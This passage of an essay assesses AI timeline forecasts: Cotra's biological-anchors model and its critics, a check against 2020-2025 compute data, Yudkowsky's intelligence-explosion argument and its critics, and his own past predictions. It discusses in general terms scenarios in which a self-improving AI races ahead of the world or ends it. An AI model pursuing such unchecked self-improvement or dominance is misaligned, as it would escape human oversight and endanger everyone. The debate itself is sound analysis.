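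Karnofsky had a better answer to the comparison with 20 watts. He would take an energy forecast seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had begun to match insects at about the power an insect uses. AI's progress had roughly followed that pattern with computation, but not with energy. He also doubted that a new approach would replace deep learning by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

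In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked with both organisations, defended the emphasis on computing. He pointed out that the computing used in AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few powers of ten. In experiments that ran old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, hardware also tended to account for more of the progress.

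Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, used chess as an example. Modern software could have matched the winner of the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have brought a saving of far more than a thousandfold. But software matters more than hardware if the goal is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could hardly reach it on any machine. The measured value of better software therefore depends on how hard the task is, and Cotra had measured it on an easy one.

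### Which inputs carried the result

In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander changed several of Cotra's inputs at once. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor, cut maximum spending from 1% of the economy to 0.1%, slowed the fall in chip prices and sped up the improvement in algorithms. Some of these changes made AGI earlier and others made it later, so they partly cancelled out. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, but this small shift doesn't show that the model is robust. Changing only the rate of algorithmic improvement would have shown him much more.

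Alexander also invented a Victorian scientist who uses the size of ships to predict when space travel will arrive. The scientist reasons that the Moon travels through space, so a ship will too once it is as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. If ships double in length every 18 years, and the scientist underestimates the Moon's diameter by a factor of ten, the predicted date is exactly 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to get that date and remarked on how easy it was. The scientist's mistake is to measure size when the real obstacle is inventing rockets.

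The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, as it had under Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips. If that continues for long enough, somebody will be able to afford even the computing that the evolution anchor calls for. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image recognition, and complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things.

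Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of ranges for important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges would have raised the chance of a very early date even if the median had stayed the same. Hobbhahn also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

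### The check against 2020 to 2025

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in 2023. He added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) applies most of Crox's findings to Cotra's model as well.

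Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Neither accounted for companies running each training job for longer. Their worst error was in algorithms, which they expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Efficiency actually rose by about 200% a year, meaning it tripled. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold they had expected.

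Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of that gap, measured in powers of ten. If Cotra had got only the algorithms input right, effective compute in her model would have grown about 8.3-fold a year, and the constant-growth calculation would have given about 2033. This supports Alexander's view that one bad input caused most of the error.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study of how much computing it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match it with 44 times less computing, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold because she expected slower progress on something as broad as transformative AI. Her adjustment explains about a third of the error in her estimate, and the rest came from the study. Researchers later found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks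 as on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. However, the new growth rates alone only moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also lowered the estimate of the computing needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², based on a judgement that AI in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. The corrected date therefore depends partly on measurement and partly on a new guess about the computing requirement, which nobody has been able to measure.

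Estimates of the growth rate also vary. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of progress in algorithms, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, measures how much less computing later models needed to match earlier ones, and finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Combined with 3.6-fold growth in computing, those gains would bring total growth to about 100-fold a year instead of tenfold. Catching up with an existing model may be much easier than building a better one, so the higher figures may not apply to the best systems.

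### Who was right

The check supports Cotra's account of what would drive progress. AI improved after 2020 largely because companies trained bigger networks with more computing power, and she forecast their spending well at a time when a billion-dollar training run sounded extravagant. Her dates have held up less well. By 2022 she had moved her median estimate to 2040, and most current estimates are earlier than that, though those are also forecasts.

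The check tested only how fast the supply of computing would grow. Most of the anchors, which are estimates of how much computing AGI needs, still have no test, but the lowest can be tested roughly. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute passed Cotra's lifetime figure of 10²⁷ in about 2024 and should reach the short-horizon figure of 10³⁰ around the end of 2026. AI has improved enormously, but it hasn't transformed the economy in her sense. Both figures are midpoints of wide ranges, so this doesn't rule them out, but they now look too low. The same growth would reach 10³³ in about 2030 and even the evolution anchor in about 2037, but sustaining it that long would take impossible amounts of money.

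Alexander is more impressed by the anchors. He argues that the extreme ones cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. He acknowledges that this may have been luck. It may also be partly because Cotra put the most weight on the middle of the range.

Yudkowsky was right that knowledge was the hard part to forecast, and Cotra's error came from the one input meant to measure it. He also seems to have been right that Cotra's dates were too late. But he expected a new approach to replace deep learning, and so far none has. Alexander defends him by arguing that he allowed for two possibilities, that deep learning would succeed quickly or that researchers would have time to find something better before 2050. Yudkowsky's essay does contain both, so the absence of a new approach doesn't refute it. But that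 absence does count against the claim that Cotra's method was useless, because one better measurement would have brought its forecast close to the dates Yudkowsky's defenders now credit him with anticipating.

Nostalgebraist was right that a few inputs determined the answer, but mainly emphasized the wrong one, the price of computing. That price fell roughly as forecast, and the important objection turned out to be the one about algorithms, which Nostalgebraist made only in passing.

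### The renewed attack

In a post about Open Philanthropy's grants on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky used Cotra's estimate as his main example of bad timelines. He compared the funder's public position to that of a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who tells passengers there is a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink within a week. In his view, conceding a small chance of early AGI did harm because it made a far too relaxed position sound responsible. He invited people to prove him wrong.

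The philosopher Toby Ord disputed that Yudkowsky's claim applied to his colleagues in Oxford. In 2017 Ord had asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for when AGI would arrive. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a middle estimate of 2034. Yudkowsky's description doesn't fit this group, although their private estimates don't show what a funder in California acted on.

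People who knew Open Philanthropy's work replied that many of its staff had expected AGI within thirty years, and that most of its AI safety spending was aimed at scenarios in which AGI came early and was dangerous. An engineer who worked on Davidson's model said its basic argument was in place by December 2021, well before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky was unconvinced. Open Philanthropy had held a contest inviting challenges to its views, and he said all the prize money went to entries arguing for later dates and lower risks.

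Others doubted that Cotra's dates had held up worse than the much earlier ones implied by Yudkowsky's public bet. Yudkowsky answered that his real point in replying to her had been that nobody knew, and that he named a direction only because people insisted on one. He added that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff".

The criticism of the 2052 median is fair, but some of the other forecasts in Cotra's report were nearly right. In 2020 she forecast that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Two years later, superforecasters expected it to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Anyone who ignored her whole report because its biology was doubtful would have missed the better forecast of how much companies were about to spend.

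## Yudkowsky's extrapolation of intelligence and its critics

Yudkowsky dismissed AGI dates that forecasters derived from the brain's computing power, but he has also drawn large conclusions from brains and evolution. He argues that AI could become far more capable than any person, and that this could happen quickly once AI can improve its own design. I. J. Good called this process an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Critics object that Yudkowsky is extending a trend beyond the available data, since nobody has observed a mind far beyond a human one in every respect.

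### From mouse to Einstein

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) places intelligence on a scale that runs from a rock through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans. The "village idiot" and Einstein, who mark the ends of the range in everyday experience, are almost at the same point on this scale. AI seemed stuck below the everyday range for decades, but on the longer scale it has been climbing slowly but steadily. If he is right, AI could spend decades below the human range and then cross it in a short time.

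In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason for thinking the range of human intelligence is narrow. If a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each of them, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. He concludes that complicated mental machinery must be nearly universal in a species, so Einstein can't have had a major mechanism that other people lacked.

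The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw a diagram of the scale and thought Einstein belonged far to the right. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that the diagram could show either how much design work it takes to produce a mind or how much that mind can accomplish. The first reading supports Yudkowsky, because evolution took vastly longer to produce the differences between chimpanzees and people than those between one person and another, but on the second, Einstein could be a long way from the village idiot. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction but replied that accomplishments depend heavily on circumstances. If a virus killed the cleverest people, he argued, the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would otherwise have managed a McDonald's. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that those physicists would have discovered relativity.

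The human range of ability in Go looks much wider when measured by the time programmers needed to find a method than by the time a program needed to learn once it had one. Programmers took about nineteen years to get from programs that a beginner could beat to AlphaGo. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and passed the best human players after three days of playing against itself.

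### What evolution seems to show

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that modest changes to a brain can bring enormous gains in ability. He also argues that the changes didn't become much harder to find. About 3.2 million years separate the early human relative *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the one before, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

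Yudkowsky has no measure of how much cleverer each species was than the last, which this comparison needs. He relies on brain sizes, preserved tools, campfires and the shape of throats, which he admits "just sort of look linear". He also thinks natural selection probably acted more strongly on brains as human ancestors came to rely on them more, which would make the number of years a poor measure of how much selection brains underwent.

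Yudkowsky's argument from brain size is more rigorous. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation allowed it to do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a slightly smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, for instance to the immune system. Over millions of years brains grew instead, so better designs must have made additional brain more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. He concedes that the argument supports only the rough conclusion that returns on thinking were not falling steeply during that period.

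He then argues that engineers should be able to increase intelligence more easily than evolution did. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a species. If it does spread, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000. Evolution also can't plan ahead, so it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, which is useless until most of its parts are in place.

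### When improvements pay for further improvements

Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He explains this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to *k* new neutrons. The reaction levelled off when *k* was below 1 and doubled every two minutes when *k* was 1.0006. Some of the neutrons came out after a delay, without which the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

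Suppose an AI makes an improvement worth 10 units, which helps it find another 10 × *k* units, and so on. If *k* stays at 0.5, the improvements add up to 20 units and then stop. At 0.9 they add up to 100. At 1 or above they never level off. A fairly small disagreement about *k* can therefore produce completely different futures, and Yudkowsky describes three:

| Return on improvement | What happens | Reason to expect it |
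|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Progress soon levels off | Many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain |
| Slightly above 1 | The economy gradually grows faster | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially, and any one AI is a small part of it |
| Well above 1, with little delay | One AI races ahead | Evolution met no steep rise in difficulty, and an AI could redesign its own mind |

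Yudkowsky favours the third. Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate, and no human inventor has been able to use a discovery to enlarge their own brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could use each gain to find the next, so gains that came steadily under evolution should come faster and faster. He is very unsure how long this would take, and allows for anything from seconds to years.

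Yudkowsky extrapolates from brain sizes, fossil dates, the slowness of natural selection, and obvious human weaknesses, such as the difficulty of multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper. The weaknesses show that there is some room for improvement above the human level. But the evolutionary record ends at that level, so it can't show how hard further gains would be. Yudkowsky argues that it would be an odd coincidence if the difficulty rose sharply just after the point that humans happened to reach. This is a good argument against a sharp rise at exactly our level, but a weaker one against a gradual rise, which would not be a coincidence. The high value of *k* for a self-improving AI is pure extrapolation, because no such AI existed to measure in 2013.

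Yudkowsky also discusses an objection that would undo much of the evolutionary evidence. Humans may have outdone chimpanzees mainly because they crossed a threshold by learning to talk, which let knowledge build up over generations. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a better brain than ours would not bring another gain of the same size. He replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, since they can't copy skills from one brain to another the way AI systems could. But he admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. His first two major critics build on this weakness.

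### Hanson's economy of small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson has been Yudkowsky's most persistent opponent on this question. They debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Hanson expects machines eventually to surpass people at nearly every mental task, and he accepts that the economy might then grow much faster. He objects to what he calls a local explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources, find a big innovation in software design, and rapidly pull ahead.

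In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks. A mind does this by combining thousands of specialised parts, or modules, and somebody has to improve each one. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that even an insect's intelligence consists largely of doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. A single project would therefore need better versions of thousands of modules, while the rest of the world was improving them too and selling the results. If AI helps everyone write better software, no single project gains a lead from it. A project that kept its discoveries secret would also lose the income it needed to grow.

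Hanson compares the local explosion to a guess that someone in the year 1000 might have made about industry. Knowing only that industry would be powerful and involve iron and coal, they might have imagined a blacksmith forging an "industry" and waving it around in the town square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson still forecasts dramatic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical post, quotes him as expecting the next transition to a faster mode of growth to take roughly a decade, based on earlier transitions in the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years.

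Yudkowsky answers that leaders keep their lead when others can't copy them. China could grow at 8% a year while Australia grew at 3% because China was importing knowledge other countries had already produced. But human ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements passed to the chimpanzees. An AI whose improvements didn't work in anyone else's system might pull ahead in the same way.

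He also doubts that the rest of the world is as strong a competitor as its size suggests. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online with help from four strong players. The game shows that adding weaker players doesn't necessarily produce a champion. It is less informative about an economy, where people divide the work and don't have to agree on each move.

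Yudkowsky's local scenario assumed that there would be few leading projects, that they would keep most of their research secret, and that their AI designs would differ too much for them to share many improvements. By late 2026 the first two assumptions roughly held, but the third did not. Most leading systems are large neural networks of similar design, and rivals have usually matched a new ability within months. Progress has also depended on enormous spending on chips and data centres, as Hanson's view would suggest.

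Hanson's predictions about how AI would gain many abilities have held up less well. He thought software might rival people "in centuries", and he had never seen a choice of overall design make a huge difference. One kind of network, trained on enormous amounts of text, has since learned to translate, program and do mathematics without engineers writing a separate module for each. So far Hanson looks closer to right about who would make the progress, and Yudkowsky about how much a general method could achieve. Neither result shows what happens after an AI can run AI research without people.

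### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thinks a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing, tools and other people. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language, never read a book, and discovered little. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world today. It took a whole civilisation to build AI, so Chollet sees no reason why a single AI could build a better one.

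Part of his case is the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that intelligence is always specialised. Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that the real world contains only a small, orderly selection of the possible problems, so methods can be more or less general in our world even if none works in every conceivable one. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. After a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times, the rule gives about a two-thirds chance of heads next time. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives 73%. A person is more general still, because they would notice a repeating pattern such as head, tail, tail, while Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads.

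The argument from high IQs is also weak. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or a million times faster than other people's, so we can learn little from his life about what such a brain could do. Yudkowsky compares Chollet's inference to concluding that humans can't reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

The two sides are more evenly matched on culture. Human Go players learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero outplayed them without either, which shows that a machine can sometimes do without cultural knowledge that people need. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules fit on a page, each game takes little computation, and the winner is always clear at the end. A program can't learn medicine by playing against itself, because the information it lacks has to come from patients' bodies. AlphaGo Zero also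 relied on a learning method that people at DeepMind invented, using the tools and knowledge that Chollet has in mind.

Chollet's best evidence is the history of science, which already has the feedback loop that an intelligence explosion needs. Scientists invent instruments, computers and mathematics that help later scientists. Yet he judges that physicists made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years. He concludes that bottlenecks elsewhere in a system always offset the gains, so self-improvement leads to steady progress rather than an explosion.

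Yudkowsky objects that the world economy also builds on its own output and has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames its record on human bureaucracies. He may be right that a single AI would avoid their failings, but he offers no evidence for this in his reply, and the closest observed case supports Chollet.

Yudkowsky also asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast but still had to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might speed up only fifty times, because experiments would hold them back. He made up the figure, though he has criticised others for inventing such numbers, but it helps clarify the disagreement. Chollet thinks brains were never much of a bottleneck in AI research, while Yudkowsky thinks removing that bottleneck would matter enormously even if others remained.

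### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A second group of critics questions whether minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that they can't, because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than ours in some respects, and he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase.

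The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. Getting one requires deciding how much each task counts, and equally reasonable choices give different rankings. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in running an office, while system B scores 50 in each. With equal weights, A leads with an average of 55 to B's 50. If running an office counts double, B leads by 50 to 43.

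This is a serious problem for the scale from mouse to Einstein, and for any claim that an AI is, say, three times as intelligent as a person. It is less of a problem for the argument for an intelligence explosion. If one system is better than another at every task that matters, no choice of weights can reverse their order. An explosion could also begin with skill at AI research alone, even if the system were weak in other areas. Yudkowsky had already suggested setting definitions aside and asking what a system can do. In his view, a machine that can build a structure enclosing a star is dangerous or useful whether or not people agree to call it intelligent.

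Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion should make both sides more cautious. They argue that AI reaches its answers by methods unlike ours, so even a very capable system will sometimes make mistakes that look absurd to people. A classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do when they see an optical illusion, and one such mistake doesn't prove that the system lacks general ability. A high score on an IQ test is also weak evidence of an AI's other abilities, because the link between those scores and wider competence was found in humans.

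Kelly also sees no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. Temperature, speed and space all seem to be finite, so he asks of human intelligence, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Yudkowsky accepts that physics sets limits but answers that a distant limit is no comfort, since nobody could survive a supernova even though its heat is finite. Kelly is right that nobody has shown where the limit is. But an intelligence explosion only requires the limit to be far enough above human intelligence, and it would be surprising if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum, because birth canals and food supplies also limited brain size.

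His most useful objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of thinking power is all that holds progress back. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and biological processes take time. Physicists a thousand times cleverer would still need a particle collider. Better thinking can help researchers choose experiments well and so run fewer, but they would still have to run some. The need for experiments therefore limits how fast an AI could progress more than how far. The objection applies most strongly to biology and least to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result at once. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but can take weeks and cost a lot.

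### Sumpter, Häggström and testability

The applied mathematician David Sumpter objected in 2013 that the whole discussion was not science. He argued that scientists build models, test their predictions against data, and revise them, and that nobody could do this with the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen around 2100. His post appeared on the blog of another mathematician, Olle Häggström, who replied the next day.

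In *No nonsense*, Häggström (2013) pointed out that nobody can yet test a forecast of the climate in 2100 either. Climate scientists derive it from things they can test, such as the greenhouse effect and the carbon cycle. A claim about the distant future can therefore be scientific if its parts can be tested. He thought research on the intelligence explosion had some testable parts, including the growth of computing power and the known biases in human thinking, though he admitted that climate science was incomparably further along.

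Häggström also read Sumpter as arguing that an intelligence explosion must be very improbable because it is so much harder than building a robot that can stand up in a light wind. He replied that a much harder task is not necessarily much less likely to be achieved, and gave his own running as an example. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all sixteen of his attempts. For the following year, he put his chance of running the first 500 metres at about 99.5% and his chance of finishing, which is much harder, at about 97%.

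Sumpter replied that he had never called an explosion unlikely. He said he could build many plausible models, some with an explosion and some without, but had no data for choosing between them. This version of the objection is much stronger, and the climate comparison doesn't answer it. Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, but nobody had measured how much an improvement in AI helps produce the next one. Häggström himself was agnostic about whether an explosion would happen, and called this return on improvement a key part of the problem.

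Yudkowsky had reached a similar view of what was missing. In his 2013 report, he asked researchers to write each position as a set of growth curves and discard any that history contradicts. Even with this method, he hoped for only a few yes-or-no answers. Sumpter was therefore right about the evidence available in 2013, but researchers have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the kind of data Yudkowsky said he needed.

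### What AI's progress has tested

The abilities of current AI are very uneven, as Kelly expected and as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. Systems that absorb far more text than anyone could read have trouble with everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. Protein structure prediction was an early sign that AI can develop one ability without the others. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI works out how to do this after a long run of self-improvement. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020, though it could do little else and hadn't improved itself.

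Kelly also claimed that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones, but recent results in mathematics count against this. Specialised DeepMind programs reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and general-purpose language models reached the gold-medal standard a year later. His claim still holds in chess, where specialised programs are far ahead.

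Mathematics also provides a test of how wide the human range is. In 2021 language models failed most of the school competition problems in the MATH test. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. AI took about 65 years of research to reach roughly the level of a weak student, and about five more to reach results no human had managed. This is close to what Yudkowsky's scale implies, at least in one subject. It also shows that human mathematicians were not at or near the maximum.

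At the rate Epoch AI found for 2020 to 2025, effective compute grows about 140,000-fold over the same five years, or 10.7-fold a year. Roughly 600-fold of that would come from more computing and 240-fold from better algorithms. Crossing the human range therefore took only a few years but required an enormous increase in inputs. That fits the argument for the first of Yudkowsky's three futures, in which each equal gain needs exponentially more effort. An AI improving itself without new chips would have to find nearly all its gains in algorithms, and nobody knows how long those gains would continue.

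Results in mathematics leave most of the dispute open for another reason. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it, so success there doesn't settle Kelly's point about experiments or Chollet's about learning from the world. These systems also didn't improve themselves unaided. People chose the methods and paid for the computing, although AI did a growing share of the work. The results show that AI can go well beyond people in a demanding field, which some critics doubted, but they don't establish the value of *k*.

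### An argument without a date

Yudkowsky argues about how far and how fast AI's abilities could grow once it improves itself, but he doesn't say when that will begin. In 2013 he said, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His reasons were largely the ones he later raised against Cotra's forecast. He also didn't know whether an AI that was less capable than people but good at programming could start the process.

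Yudkowsky mentioned that his median date was forty-five years earlier than Carl Shulman's. Shulman had taken part in the debate with Hanson and knew the arguments well. Both men gave wide ranges, but such a large gap shows that the arguments about evolution and self-improvement do little to narrow down the year.

Yudkowsky's argument can affect estimates of the time between AI that can do AI research and AI that surpasses people at everything. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI that can do AI research in 2032. One thinks returns on improvement are high and expects AI to surpass people at everything in 2033, while the other thinks returns fall quickly and expects this in 2060. Their disagreement about the argument accounts for the whole 27-year difference, but neither could have derived the 2032 date from it.

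## Yudkowsky's own predictions

Yudkowsky named several dates himself before he began telling other people to stop doing so. He named most of them in his late teens and early twenties, when he was trying to bring about what he called the Singularity, the creation of an intelligence greater than human. Critics cite these dates as evidence about his judgement. But he has made few predictions that anyone can score, and he disowned the earliest ones long ago.

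### Dates from 1996 to 2001

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes an essay by Yudkowsky dated 1996. He extrapolated the speed of computers, added a simple model of computers improving their own hardware, and arrived at 2021.

By 1999 Yudkowsky was more worried about nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom. In a passage quoted in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022), he remembered a graph on which the smallest thing people could manipulate would shrink to a single atom in about 2035. He thought the graph was out of date, because laboratories could already place single atoms and make any DNA sequence they liked. He believed that Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, was then suggesting 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010", but nobody has built the technology he had in mind. He also thought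 somebody was virtually certain to misuse it and could destroy the planet with it, so he wanted superintelligent AI to come first.

This fear shaped his dates for AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he set 2010 as the target for a self-improving AI and said he would prefer 2005. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, and warned that it was not the most likely date. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a "hoped-for timeline" in which his institute would test an AI in July 2007 on the whole planet's spare computing power. It would be unfair to count a deadline or a hope as a failed forecast.

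Yudkowsky made forecasts of his own in 2001. A correspondent asked why his date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he replied that his range still went up to 2020 but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He said the main reason was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing it needed by three or four powers of ten, using the argument about slow neurons that he made again twenty years later against Cotra's forecast. Nanotechnology and several other fields had moved faster than he expected. Finally, he was now asking how soon he would have to do anything he wanted to do before the Singularity, rather than how absurd it was to expect a pension.

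The last reason, about planning, would justify an early date even if a later one were more likely. The argument about neurons could show only that AI might need less computing than a brain. The date depended on Yudkowsky's mistaken belief that he knew how to write the program.

That year his institute published its best guess that its final AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky later explained that he had chosen a range of 2005 to 2020 by taking his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside them. The Singularity had not happened by 2020.

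He was also wrong about the method. The 2000 plan rejected the idea that a mind takes "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Its model was Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that used hand-written rules of thumb and could revise them. The plan called for a huge amount of original programming, and Yudkowsky thought the main talent required was the patience to write every feature the program needed. He was attacking earlier schools of AI in general, but the phrase he rejected fairly describes the large neural networks that succeeded. One defender points out that a few dozen lines of code can define such a network, which fits Yudkowsky's later view that a simple, general design could achieve a great deal, though the enormous amount of hardware fits that view much less well.

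### A bet on 2030 and a forecast about mathematics

In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander describes the bet as Yudkowsky giving even odds, though not with total seriousness, that AI would end the world by 2030.

The odds are even only if the thirteen-year wait is ignored. If Yudkowsky could earn 3% a year above inflation, the $200 due in 2030 would be equivalent to about $136 in 2017, and he would break even if he thought the world had a 27% chance of ending by 2030. At 5.5%, he would break even with no chance of its ending. The bet is partly a loan, so it doesn't show that he thought the chance was 50%. It also isn't a bet on when AGI will arrive, since someone who expected AGI in 2029 and a catastrophe in 2031 would expect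 to lose.

His forecast about mathematics is more informative. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, so they looked for an event to which they gave different odds. They chose an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. By early 2022, Christiano had given this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

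Yudkowsky gave the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did. A reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the same reader should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 52% to 48%. Yudkowsky therefore had more to gain from this forecast than to lose. He also did better than the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who gave nearly the same event a lower probability.

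But the result is weak evidence about sudden jumps. A DeepMind system had finished one point short of gold the year before, so progress looks fairly smooth. One reader who reviewed the 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano judged Christiano slightly ahead overall, mainly because he had expected AI to attract very large revenue and investment before AGI. The same reader found Yudkowsky hard to grade because he had mostly avoided confident predictions.

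### Garfinkel's case for trusting him less

Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky published a 2022 essay that treated a catastrophe from AI as almost certain. Although the essay contained few new arguments, it alarmed many people in effective altruism, and Garfinkel thought they were relying on Yudkowsky's reputation. People who haven't studied a subject have good reason to rely on someone who has, but they should then want to know how that person's earlier predictions turned out.

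Garfinkel gives six examples but calls only the first two, Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology and AI, fairly clear-cut. Both times, Yudkowsky expected a new technology to transform or destroy the world within about ten years, and he organised his working life around that belief. Garfinkel sees the same pattern in Yudkowsky's later forecast of doom. He concludes that Yudkowsky's risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other clever person who has spent a long time on the subject.

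His third example is the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that could then reprogram itself. Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky badly underrated the importance of computing power and data. He also writes that Yudkowsky thought the economy might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in the exchange Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Hanson raised that figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. His forecast is still extreme, but he said only that it would happen at some point, so nobody can yet say it was wrong.

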